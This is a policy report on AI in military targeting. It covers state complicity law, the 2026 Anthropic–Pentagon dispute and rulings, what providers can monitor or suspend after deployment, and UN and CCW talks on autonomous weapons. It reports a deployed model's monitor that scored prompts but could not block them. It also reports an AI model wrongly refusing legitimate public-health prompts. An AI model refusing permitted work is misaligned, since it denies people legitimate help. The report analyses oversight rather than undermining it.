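A state that supplied the image or the software has a legal reason to care about the final decision. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the main rule in 2001 as Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007.

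Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances that make the act unlawful and the act would also be unlawful if the helping state had done it. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act and that the help must contribute significantly to it. Lawyers disagree about intent, particularly about whether it is enough to know that a violation is practically certain.

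The table applies these conditions to the warehouse. The answers are analysis, and a court would need far more facts.

| What the supplying state did | Would it probably share responsibility? |
|---|---|
| Sent an image in good faith, and the striking state made a reasonable mistake | No. The strike may not have been unlawful at all |
| Warned that the image was eleven days old, and the striking state ignored the warning | Probably not for this strike, but continuing to send images after several such strikes would be risky |
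| Sent coordinates knowing that the building was a working clinic with no military use | Yes, if it meant them for the attack |
| Sold a general image-recognition model years earlier | Probably not, unless it learned of unlawful strikes and kept supporting the model for them |

Training data is usually even further removed from a particular strike. Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data in August 2026 to train military AI. If a British system later misidentified a building, Ukraine's contribution would probably be too remote to make Ukraine responsible, unless it had known that Britain would use the data for unlawful attacks.

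The condition that the act must be unlawful for both states matters because Additional Protocol I binds Britain but not the United States. If Britain broke a rule that exists only in the treaty, the United States would not be responsible under Article 16 for helping. Britain would also not be responsible under that article for helping the United States do something that only the treaty forbids, because the act would not be unlawful for the United States. British officers who helped plan the attack would still have their own duties under the treaty.

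The Geneva Conventions also place a broader duty on states to "ensure respect" for their rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as forbidding a state from giving help that it expects its partner to use for violations, even without proof of intent. The United States does not accept that the duty extends this far to other states' conduct, so allies on one network may disagree about when they must stop sharing data.

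A German case came close to testing these questions. Two Yemenis complained that Germany had failed to act against American drone strikes for which the United States relayed data through its air base at Ramstein. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany could have a duty to protect people abroad if there was a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The court did not find such a danger and rejected the complaint. It applied the German constitution rather than Article 16, but the ruling suggests that a pattern of unlawful strikes would matter more than one mistake.

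Oktenli's log could make governments nervous because an ally that can see how its data contributed to each strike will find it harder to claim ignorance later. Clear conditions on the data's use would offer some protection. If Ally A had shared a radar track only for strikes with human approval, and Ally B ignored that condition, A could cite the condition as evidence that it had not intended to help with an unapproved attack.

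International law also does not require investigators to choose only one of Oktenli's candidates. Several states can each be responsible for their own part in the same strike, and a commander can separately face criminal liability. However, the 2001 articles do not cover the company that wrote the software. Unless its conduct counts as a state's own, its obligations come mainly from its contract and national law.

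## What technology companies can check, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what such a contract may forbid. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused to give up two limits, and the government excluded the company from military systems. The lawsuits that followed made public many details showing that a provider can see and control very little once its model is on a military network.

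### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes both sides' emails and orders. National security users had their own version of the model, Claude Gov, and a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. That policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

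In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

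Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave technical as well as moral reasons for the company's limits. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that the limits were based on what the company knew about how its models behave and fail. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated.

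Michael described the negotiations very differently. In a memo of 2 March he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. But if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, his worry was reasonable, because an officer wouldn't have time to call a supplier for permission with a missile 20 seconds away.

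Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. The executive might have been worried about Claude's performance or the morality of the raid, but nobody has established which. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

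### The deadline and the "supply chain risk"

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security, while the label would treat it as a danger to national security.

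Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, but accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. Claude was still part of Maven when the war against Iran began the following day.

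Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

They did not reach an agreement. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had switched months earlier. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than both. Neither remark is about accuracy. He also said the Pentagon was wrong to have relied on a single model, whoever made it.

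### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
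| Is a hostile motive necessary? | In effect, yes | No |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |

The California judge also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The appeals court majority disagreed, finding that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant.

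The courts' disagreement about future versions of the model matters more for allied checks. In California, Anthropic gave evidence that nobody at the company can access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut it. The appeals court replied that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each of them through training. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI three months from now would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That is a good reason to test every new version, but a weaker reason to single out one company, because the other providers also retrain their models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

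Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being treated as a national security threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a related complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A provider that fears exclusion will probably hesitate to put even a modest targeting check in a contract, such as a ban on using images more than 48 hours old.

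On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree, citing its reversal of pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the exclusion under the 2018 law stays in force, although the other designation no longer applies.

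### What other suppliers agreed to

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of related documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The government heavily redacted many of the pages, so outsiders can only partly compare the terms.

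| Company | Limit or safeguard | Weakness for a pre-strike check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contract ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Does not cover software that advises |
| OpenAI | A "safety layer" reportedly agreed with the Pentagon | Amodei called it "safety theater" |
| Google | Ordinary terms of service | Google reportedly suspended them in contracts with Israel |
| Palantir | A tool that searches for civilian sites near a target | The customer chooses the radius and most of the lists |

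Amodei's comment on OpenAI comes from a leaked memo he wrote to his staff as his rival announced its own Pentagon deal, so it is hardly neutral. If the safety layer is software that screens incoming requests, it could at least act at the moment of use, which a contract clause can't.

The report about Google comes from Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which says Amazon did the same. The statement also says that in April 2026 more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified military operations.

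The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies may be growing more alike. If Pentagon officials follow Hegseth's January memo, every new AI contract will permit any lawful use, and providers will differ mainly in their technical safeguards.

Those safeguards may change too. According to a companion article in The Intercept, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests. An officer checking the warehouse needs a model that will discuss rocket stores and also warn her that the image is eleven days old. Training a model to refuse less could also make it warn less, so testers should measure refusals and warnings separately.

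### What a provider can see and stop

A provider can test a model, limit its uses, keep logs and suspend the service. How well each measure works depends mainly on where the model runs. The table's column on classified networks is based on Anthropic's evidence about Claude Gov, and the other two columns are this report's own analysis.

| Check | Provider's own cloud | Classified network | Offline device |
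|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release and during use | Before delivery, after which the military runs its own tests | Before delivery, but the device may hold a compressed copy |
| Limiting uses | Can block requests | Contract and training only | Contract and training only |
| Logging | Can read the logs | Cannot read prompts or risk scores | Only if someone brings the logs back |
| Suspension | At once | Can only withhold the next version | Can only withhold the next version |

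Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Before the military used a new version, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested it on prompts resembling real work. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests, although it answered questions and responded to feedback. The company could not enforce its limits on use with technology or directly verify compliance, so it relied on the customer's promises to follow them.

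A provider has more power over a model that runs on its own cloud, and can do more damage by mistake. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during targeting could endanger civilians as well as soldiers, for example if the model declined to summarize a report that happened to mention the clinic.

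Even with full access to its cloud, a provider could not judge the warehouse strike. It might see the satellite image without the intercepted phone data, or a summary of both without the sources. Proportionality would be even harder to judge, because the military advantage of destroying the rockets depends on the commander's plans. A company that knew all of this would also be an attractive target for spies.

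A company could learn something useful without any of those secrets if the military released only how many nominations each officer reviewed, how long each file stayed open, how often someone overrode a warning, and which model version was running. An outsider could then see, for example, that one officer had cleared 342 targets in a twelve-hour day, but not what the targets were. Armed forces may want to hide their pace during a war, so they might release the data a few months late. That would be too late to save anyone in that campaign, but the company could still use the data when negotiating its next contract.

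Suspending service is a crude way to control how software is used in targeting. If the software also checks for schools and hospitals around each target, switching it off removes that safeguard, while the bombing may continue by older methods. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude, which gives some idea of how long an orderly replacement takes. A provider could instead refuse to renew a contract or to deliver the next version, with much less risk to people in the middle of an operation.

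### Who decides which uses are acceptable

Hegseth's case rests on democratic control, since voters can replace a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. If every provider wrote its own rules, a commander using software from four companies would have to follow four private codes as well as her allies' national caveats. One of those companies might also change its rules during a war. The appeals court gave this view considerable weight. It held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

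However, the argument does not require a company to sell. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the California judge agreed that the department was free to choose one.

A clause permitting all lawful uses also leaves open how accurate a model must be. The law of war sets no acceptable error rate for software, so the clause would not by itself stop the military from using a model that mislabels one flour depot in ten. What counts as lawful also differs among coalition members. A British officer who acts on an American model's output still has duties under Additional Protocol I that the United States never accepted.

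The argument for holding providers responsible for foreseeable misuse rests on what they know about their models. If a company's own tests show that its model often mistakes food depots for arms stores, the company can foresee that someone using the model might bomb a food depot. Courts may come to accept this argument. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal from August 2026, cites an American appeals court that upheld a $42 million verdict against the defense contractor CACI that year. The jury had held CACI responsible for harm connected with work it did on the government's instructions. Courts have not yet applied this reasoning to a company that supplies AI.

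Providers can foresee faults like this much better than they can foresee a particular strike, so a duty to disclose known faults and announce changes would fit what they know fairly well. This duty would not give the company a veto, so the Pentagon could accept it and keep its "any lawful use" clause.

### Limits that miss the warehouse

Anthropic's limit on weapons would not have affected the warehouse strike, because the software only recommends a target. Claude's reported work in Iran did not breach the limit either, as long as people made the final decisions. Nobody has shown that Claude summarized the outdated database entry on the school at Minab, but doing so would also have been within the terms.

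Drawing the line there is defensible because Anthropic objected to a use for which it thought its model too unreliable, and a person who reviews a recommendation has a chance to catch the error. The defense is weaker when that person has 43 seconds to review it. Amnesty International and the other signatories of the June statement argue that such systems can reduce human review to a formality. They quote Anthropic's statement that frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and raise the same concern about software that generates targets.

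### A contract with a neutral auditor

The August proposal is meant to close this gap. Its author, who had left Google DeepMind, wrote it with Google in mind and wanted to avoid weaknesses that lawyers had found in Anthropic's limits. It would apply to AI that contributes materially to selecting targets and directing force at them, even if the company supplies only one component.

A named person would have to form an independent judgment on each engagement, considering the target, the risk to noncombatants and the law. A system would fail if it produced recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly, even if people approved them. Reviewers would consider the number of recommendations per person, the time per decision, the quality of the information and the design of the interface. The proposal sets no fixed limits for these, so a company could still accept 43 seconds per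 decision in one contract and reject it in another.

A customer that demanded "all lawful use" would have to show the company the legal analysis behind the intended uses. An auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. This is a sensible way around the secrecy problem, since the auditor could hold a security clearance and report only whether the military had kept to the terms. But both sides may want the contract to continue, and so have a reason to choose a lenient auditor. In a coalition, the allies who act on the outputs should probably have a say in choosing the auditor.

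Inside the company, a panel of four people from AI research, two from the sales side and one independent expert would review contracts. They would normally have ten business days to review a sensitive contract before the company signed it, with a possible ten-day extension. They could not block the contract, but an annual report to the company's AI employees would include the number of times the chief executive had overruled them. Embarrassment can influence managers, especially when staff are already signing open letters, but an ally would not see the report unless the company shared it.

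The proposal gives a company 30 days to correct a targeting violation in an existing contract, which is slow for a war. If reviewers had reported a violation on the first day of the Iran campaign, the deadline would have come after American forces had struck more than 11,000 targets.

Several other details would cause trouble in practice:

- **Intelligence analysis.** The proposal exempts analysis that supports human targeting decisions without replacing them. A sales team could describe the warehouse software that way. The reviewers are supposed to resolve doubtful cases in favor of coverage, which helps, but they can be overruled.
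- **Offline use.** Any targeting work would have to run on a cloud where the company can monitor and suspend it. Claude Gov would not have qualified. Neither would the equipment that Mike Hart wants for a corvette cut off from headquarters, which is when its crew would need it most.
- **Shared outputs.** The military could not give another government access to the AI without telling the company. The officer at the warehouse receives only a nomination, though, so the company might never learn that her air force was involved.

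The appeals court's ruling a month later made the suspension requirement much riskier for companies. The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, and a switch that lets the provider turn off a targeting system fits that description better than anything Anthropic had. Congress could solve this by stating that safeguards disclosed in a contract are not a supply chain risk.

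### UNIDIR's voluntary framework

A company would take less risk if its competitors accepted the same terms. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and the UN human rights office are working on voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes the planned guidance, which would also give governments a clearer idea of how to purchase responsibly.

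The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others chose to stay anonymous, so it is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Palantir is taking part. Contributing does not mean endorsing the result or promising to follow it.

It is unclear whether the framework's guidelines exist yet. UNIDIR (2026) announced the framework's launch at an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February, and wrote as if the guidelines already existed. But the project page treats them as still in development and invites companies to help. On 28 October, Khotcholava (2026) was still arguing in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, a UNIDIR article, that states need a shared framework because companies make design choices long before anyone deploys a system.

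Those choices cover data, testing and support after delivery, all areas where providers know more than their customers. If the guidelines called for every provider to publish which things its model confuses with each other, an officer could look up the warehouse software before relying on it. The risk is that the guidelines become another list of principles as general as NATO's. Even if they are voluntary, governments can give them force by refusing to buy from companies that ignore them. Disclosure would be easier to require than limits on use because it doesn't restrict the buyer.

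### The call to stop supplying AI for targeting

The organizations and individuals behind the statement of 16 June 2026 want companies and states to halt the supply of AI for the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it, rather than improve the checks on it. They explicitly include large language models and software that only advises. They also ask states to stop using AI in targeting and to disclose how they use it now. For AI that supports other military decisions, they would allow sales to resume once real human control, accountability and transparency are possible.

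Their main reason is that AI changes how armed forces fight, in addition to introducing its own errors. They note that the United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of the Iran war. They think no technical or procedural fix, including a "human in the loop" or guardrails inside a model, can currently make up for this speed. If they are right, a shared pre-strike check could do harm by making fast targeting look respectable.

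The concern about speed is serious, and the time budgets for Iran partly support it, but the evidence does not show that no procedure can help. Checking the target against a public map would quite possibly have saved the school at Minab. A complete halt would stop militaries from using AI to make that check or to find clinics near a target. Human analysts also make mistakes without AI, including the targeting error that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A narrower halt could cover software that nominates targets but still allow software used to find reasons not to strike.

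If one company withdrew, it would probably achieve little. Maven had new models within months of the break with Anthropic, and its users reportedly preferred them. The signatories seem aware of this, since they address states as well as companies and acknowledge that a provider may have little control after it signs a contract. They refer companies already under contract to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company linked to abuses should use whatever leverage it has to end them.

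### Allies that depend on American suppliers

The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might cut off or alter a model it relied on. Allies that use American AI have the same worry about the company, and they also worry about the American government. British officials' fear of an American "kill switch" became easier to understand on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models did not return until 1 July.

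Foreign users lost those models for 19 days, half the length of the Iran campaign. A better contract with Anthropic would not have prevented the loss, because the order came from a government department that was not a party to the contract. If an allied headquarters had been using one of the models for a second check of target files, it would have had to find a substitute, test it and retrain its staff, or continue without that check.

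An ally can protect itself against a cutoff by keeping a tested version of the model on its own network. Anthropic's evidence in court suggests that a provider could not switch such a copy off, although an export order might still stop updates and support. But the provider can no longer monitor how anyone uses the model, so allies that choose this route need to keep logs themselves and let someone outside the targeting staff read them.

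A second supplier would help too, ideally a European one not subject to American export controls. The Pentagon has reached a similar conclusion and now wants several models, but more models require more testing. Suppose Maven offers three models and each provider releases a new version every two months, for a total of 18 versions a year. Testing every version with 60 planted errors in 1,200 files, at one person-hour per file, would take 21,600 person-hours, or 2,700 eight-hour shifts. A small ally could not staff that alone. Ten allies could take 270 shifts each, provided they trusted one another's results and the providers told all of them, not only the Pentagon, when a model had changed.

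## The United Nations talks, the REAIM summits and the US-led declaration

A contract binds only a company and its customer, and NATO's texts cover only 32 countries, so most of the world's armed forces are outside both. Their governments discuss military AI mainly in four forums, none of which has produced a test that an AI output must pass before an attack. The forum closest to a written rule excludes software that only gives advice.

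| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What members have agreed that bears on a pre-strike check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | International law applies to military AI |
| Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 128 states parties, with others observing | Consensus | Limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration, and measures against automation bias |
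| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Governments, companies and researchers, but not Russia | Each state chooses whether to endorse a text | Human responsibility, testing and training |
| US-led Political Declaration | Nearly 60 endorsing states | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Tests for each defined use, trained users and a way to switch the system off |

### The General Assembly and the June exchanges

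In December 2024 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. Members affirmed that international law applies to military AI from design to use. They also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, particularly on uses other than autonomous weapons, such as software that flags potential targets.

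A year later the United States had joined the opposition. Resolution 80/58, of 5 December 2025, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI and on what the UN should do next. The United States and Russia both voted against it, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, and the United States then stayed away from the exchanges. It had argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would be a gross violation of national sovereignty.

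The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first of their kind under UN auspices. Experts described Maven's role in the Iran campaign, and many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment. The American officials who could have explained how long approvals took did not attend.

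Participants considered measures ranging from exchanging information to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Russia's representative rejected anything binding, and the meeting reached no consensus on measures. One idea was a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing humans. In the warehouse example, a strict government could take this to rule out the software's nomination, because the nomination leads to a bomb, while a lenient one could say that the commander made the decision and the software only advised her. The pledge would have to specify whether it covers nominations before it could change anyone's behavior.

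Exchanging information might be more useful at first, though it sounds weaker, if states began with figures such as the share of AI-nominated targets that reviewers reject and the median time they spend on each one.

Most states in Geneva wanted a permanent UN process, and many favored an open-ended working group, a body that any member state can join. Several wanted to give it a narrower agenda, for example ways for states to build trust in one another or the responsible design of military AI. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, proposed that governments use the following months to prepare options for the Assembly's autumn session.

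The timing made this difficult. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, met in October, but the parties to the weapons convention would not decide the future of their own talks until late November. According to Just Security, the Dutch and South Koreans risked overlapping with the older talks if they launched a new process in October, and losing momentum if they waited.

On 29 October, 163 states in the First Committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons that called on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained. It is much less clear what the committee did about military AI more broadly. Løvold's report does not mention a new working group, and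 the broad support for one in June does not show that governments created it.

### What the autonomous weapons talks agreed

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 as a framework to which they could add a protocol for each type of weapon. It has five protocols, the most recent from 2003. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used.

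A group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2016. In 2023 the parties told it to draw up "elements" of an instrument, "preferably before the end of 2025", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Its Dutch chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UN transcript, 2026).

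*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of that report. In that account, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control. They should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also take measures against automation bias and bias in data and AI models. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

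The measures against automation bias would suit the warehouse case, where the main risk is that an officer trusts the 0.91 figure. But the experts kept the exclusion in their June working text for attacks in which people determine the specific target, and the report adds that people must also determine the timing.

This exclusion could let a state escape the rules by adding a very hurried human approval, which might not make the strike any safer. Suppose a drone's software picks a building and an officer has three seconds to confirm it. Her government can say that a person determined the target, so none of the limits apply, even though they would apply if it removed the officer.

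Negotiators could reduce this problem by specifying what it means to determine a target. They might require the person to have examined evidence other than the software's recommendation and to have had a real chance to reject the recommendation. The convention would then contain something close to a pre-strike check, even though it covers weapons that act by themselves. Officials who want to keep decision support out of the talks would presumably resist this requirement, and outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance.

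The International Committee of the Red Cross was dissatisfied for another reason. It thought the experts had only confirmed general principles of the law of war and had failed to agree on what any prohibition or restriction should contain. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behavior users cannot predict had wide support but was left out of the final text.

### What the November review conference decided

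The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the final document posted by the UN's disarmament office, they told the expert group to produce "an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group must specify how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice, and consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 it will report to the parties and recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol.

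The parties moved forward a little, from collecting elements to writing a text, though their decision does not include the word "negotiate". They gave the group less time to write the text than any of the main proposals would have.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 |
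| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees | A new protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | End of 2029 | 30 |
| Decision of the conference | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 20 |

The first ten of those days are 1 to 5 March and 30 August to 3 September 2027. The UN puts the cost of ten days at $348,700, shared among the convention's 128 parties, so money is unlikely to be the reason for the short schedule.

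Russia slowed the conference from the start. The parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. The final document does not name anyone who objected, but EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) relays reports that Russia opposed the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil-society groups.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, and some of the account is second-hand because the meeting was closed. By Thursday evening, states had put the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday the supporters of a treaty offered a "framework protocol", then a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding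 elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text on the screen still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

Reactions differed sharply. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In August the Red Cross and the UN had jointly said the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Løvold concludes that serious supporters of a treaty must now look elsewhere. The Swiss have a point that the group will at last be drafting, but after ten years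 of talks it still does not know what kind of text to draft.

### Why consensus protects the major powers

Under consensus, one objection can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Their positions did not change the mandate, although they would make up about 77 percent of the convention's parties if all 98 belong to it.

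Panama has the same formal veto as Russia, but a veto can only block new rules, so it is most useful to governments that are content with the existing ones. States with advanced targeting software could lose the most freedom under new rules. They can also better withstand the diplomatic pressure on a country that blocks an agreement alone.

A government that dislikes binding rules will have more chances to block them, because the expert group has to agree on its text and recommendation, and the parties have to agree to adopt a protocol. Even then, a protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. The United States could therefore allow the parties to adopt a protocol in 2028 and never join it.

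The General Assembly can pass a resolution over such objections. Just Security notes that the Assembly's rules require only a simple majority, although Article 18 of the UN Charter requires two thirds for important questions such as recommendations on peace and security. The October vote met both standards, with 163 in favor and five against. But resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and governments that vote against them have no legal duty to follow them.

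The Assembly could also call a conference that adopts a treaty by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty received 122 votes in favour, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set strict rules that do not apply to the armies that use the weapons most. Customary law would not easily bind those armies either. Custom depends on what states do and accept as law, and a state that openly and consistently objects while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it.

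A treaty adopted by majority vote could still have an effect, because it would bind any US allies that joined, and their officers fly in the same coalitions as US forces and supply some of the data. It might also make companies and banks wary. But this kind of pressure has limits when a government thinks it needs a weapon. The United States never joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, and it sent them to Ukraine in 2023.

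### What the main states want

In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding instrument would be easier to update as technology and military practice change, and that states could apply it immediately instead of waiting for ratification. The United States added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

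The argument about updating is a good one for pre-strike checks. A limit on the age of images that made sense in 2026 may be far too lax once satellites pass over every hour, and amending a treaty takes years. But a non-binding text is effective only if governments keep working on it, and the United States had already suspended work on its own non-binding declaration when it made this argument.

Russia says that existing law is enough. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called it "premature" to develop restrictions or bans. Unlike the United States, Russia attended the June exchanges, and it said it could accept a dialogue on military AI if it was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. It proposed holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member but decides by consensus. The United States had just forced the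 Commission to meet only informally in 2026 by opposing an agenda item on emerging technologies. Just Security therefore suspects that Russia chose this venue to cause trouble.

Russia is right that the duties to verify a target and avoid excessive harm already exist. They also existed at Minab, but the reviewers there had no procedure requiring them to check anything other than an old database entry. This is also a problem for the treaty's supporters, because a protocol that only repeated the general duties would not supply such a procedure.

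China voted for resolution 80/58, attended in June and supported a new UN process. It says it favors a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but it abstained in October on the resolution calling for negotiations. Its earlier proposals may help explain this. In a 2022 paper, China said unacceptable autonomous weapons have several traits, including that no one can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on that basis would restrict China little. Just Security expects China to be cautious about limits on its current military advantages.

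The Netherlands has put more diplomatic work into the subject than almost any other country. It chaired the expert group, started the REAIM summits and sponsored the General Assembly resolutions with South Korea. Both countries are American allies and want a process that includes companies and covers more than autonomous weapons. They can bring other governments together, but neither can make the United States attend. Their two efforts are also in tension, because they want a universal forum at the UN while running summits to which Russia has not been invited. Russia calls those summits "destructive" and sees them as an attempt by a small group to impose ready-made solutions.

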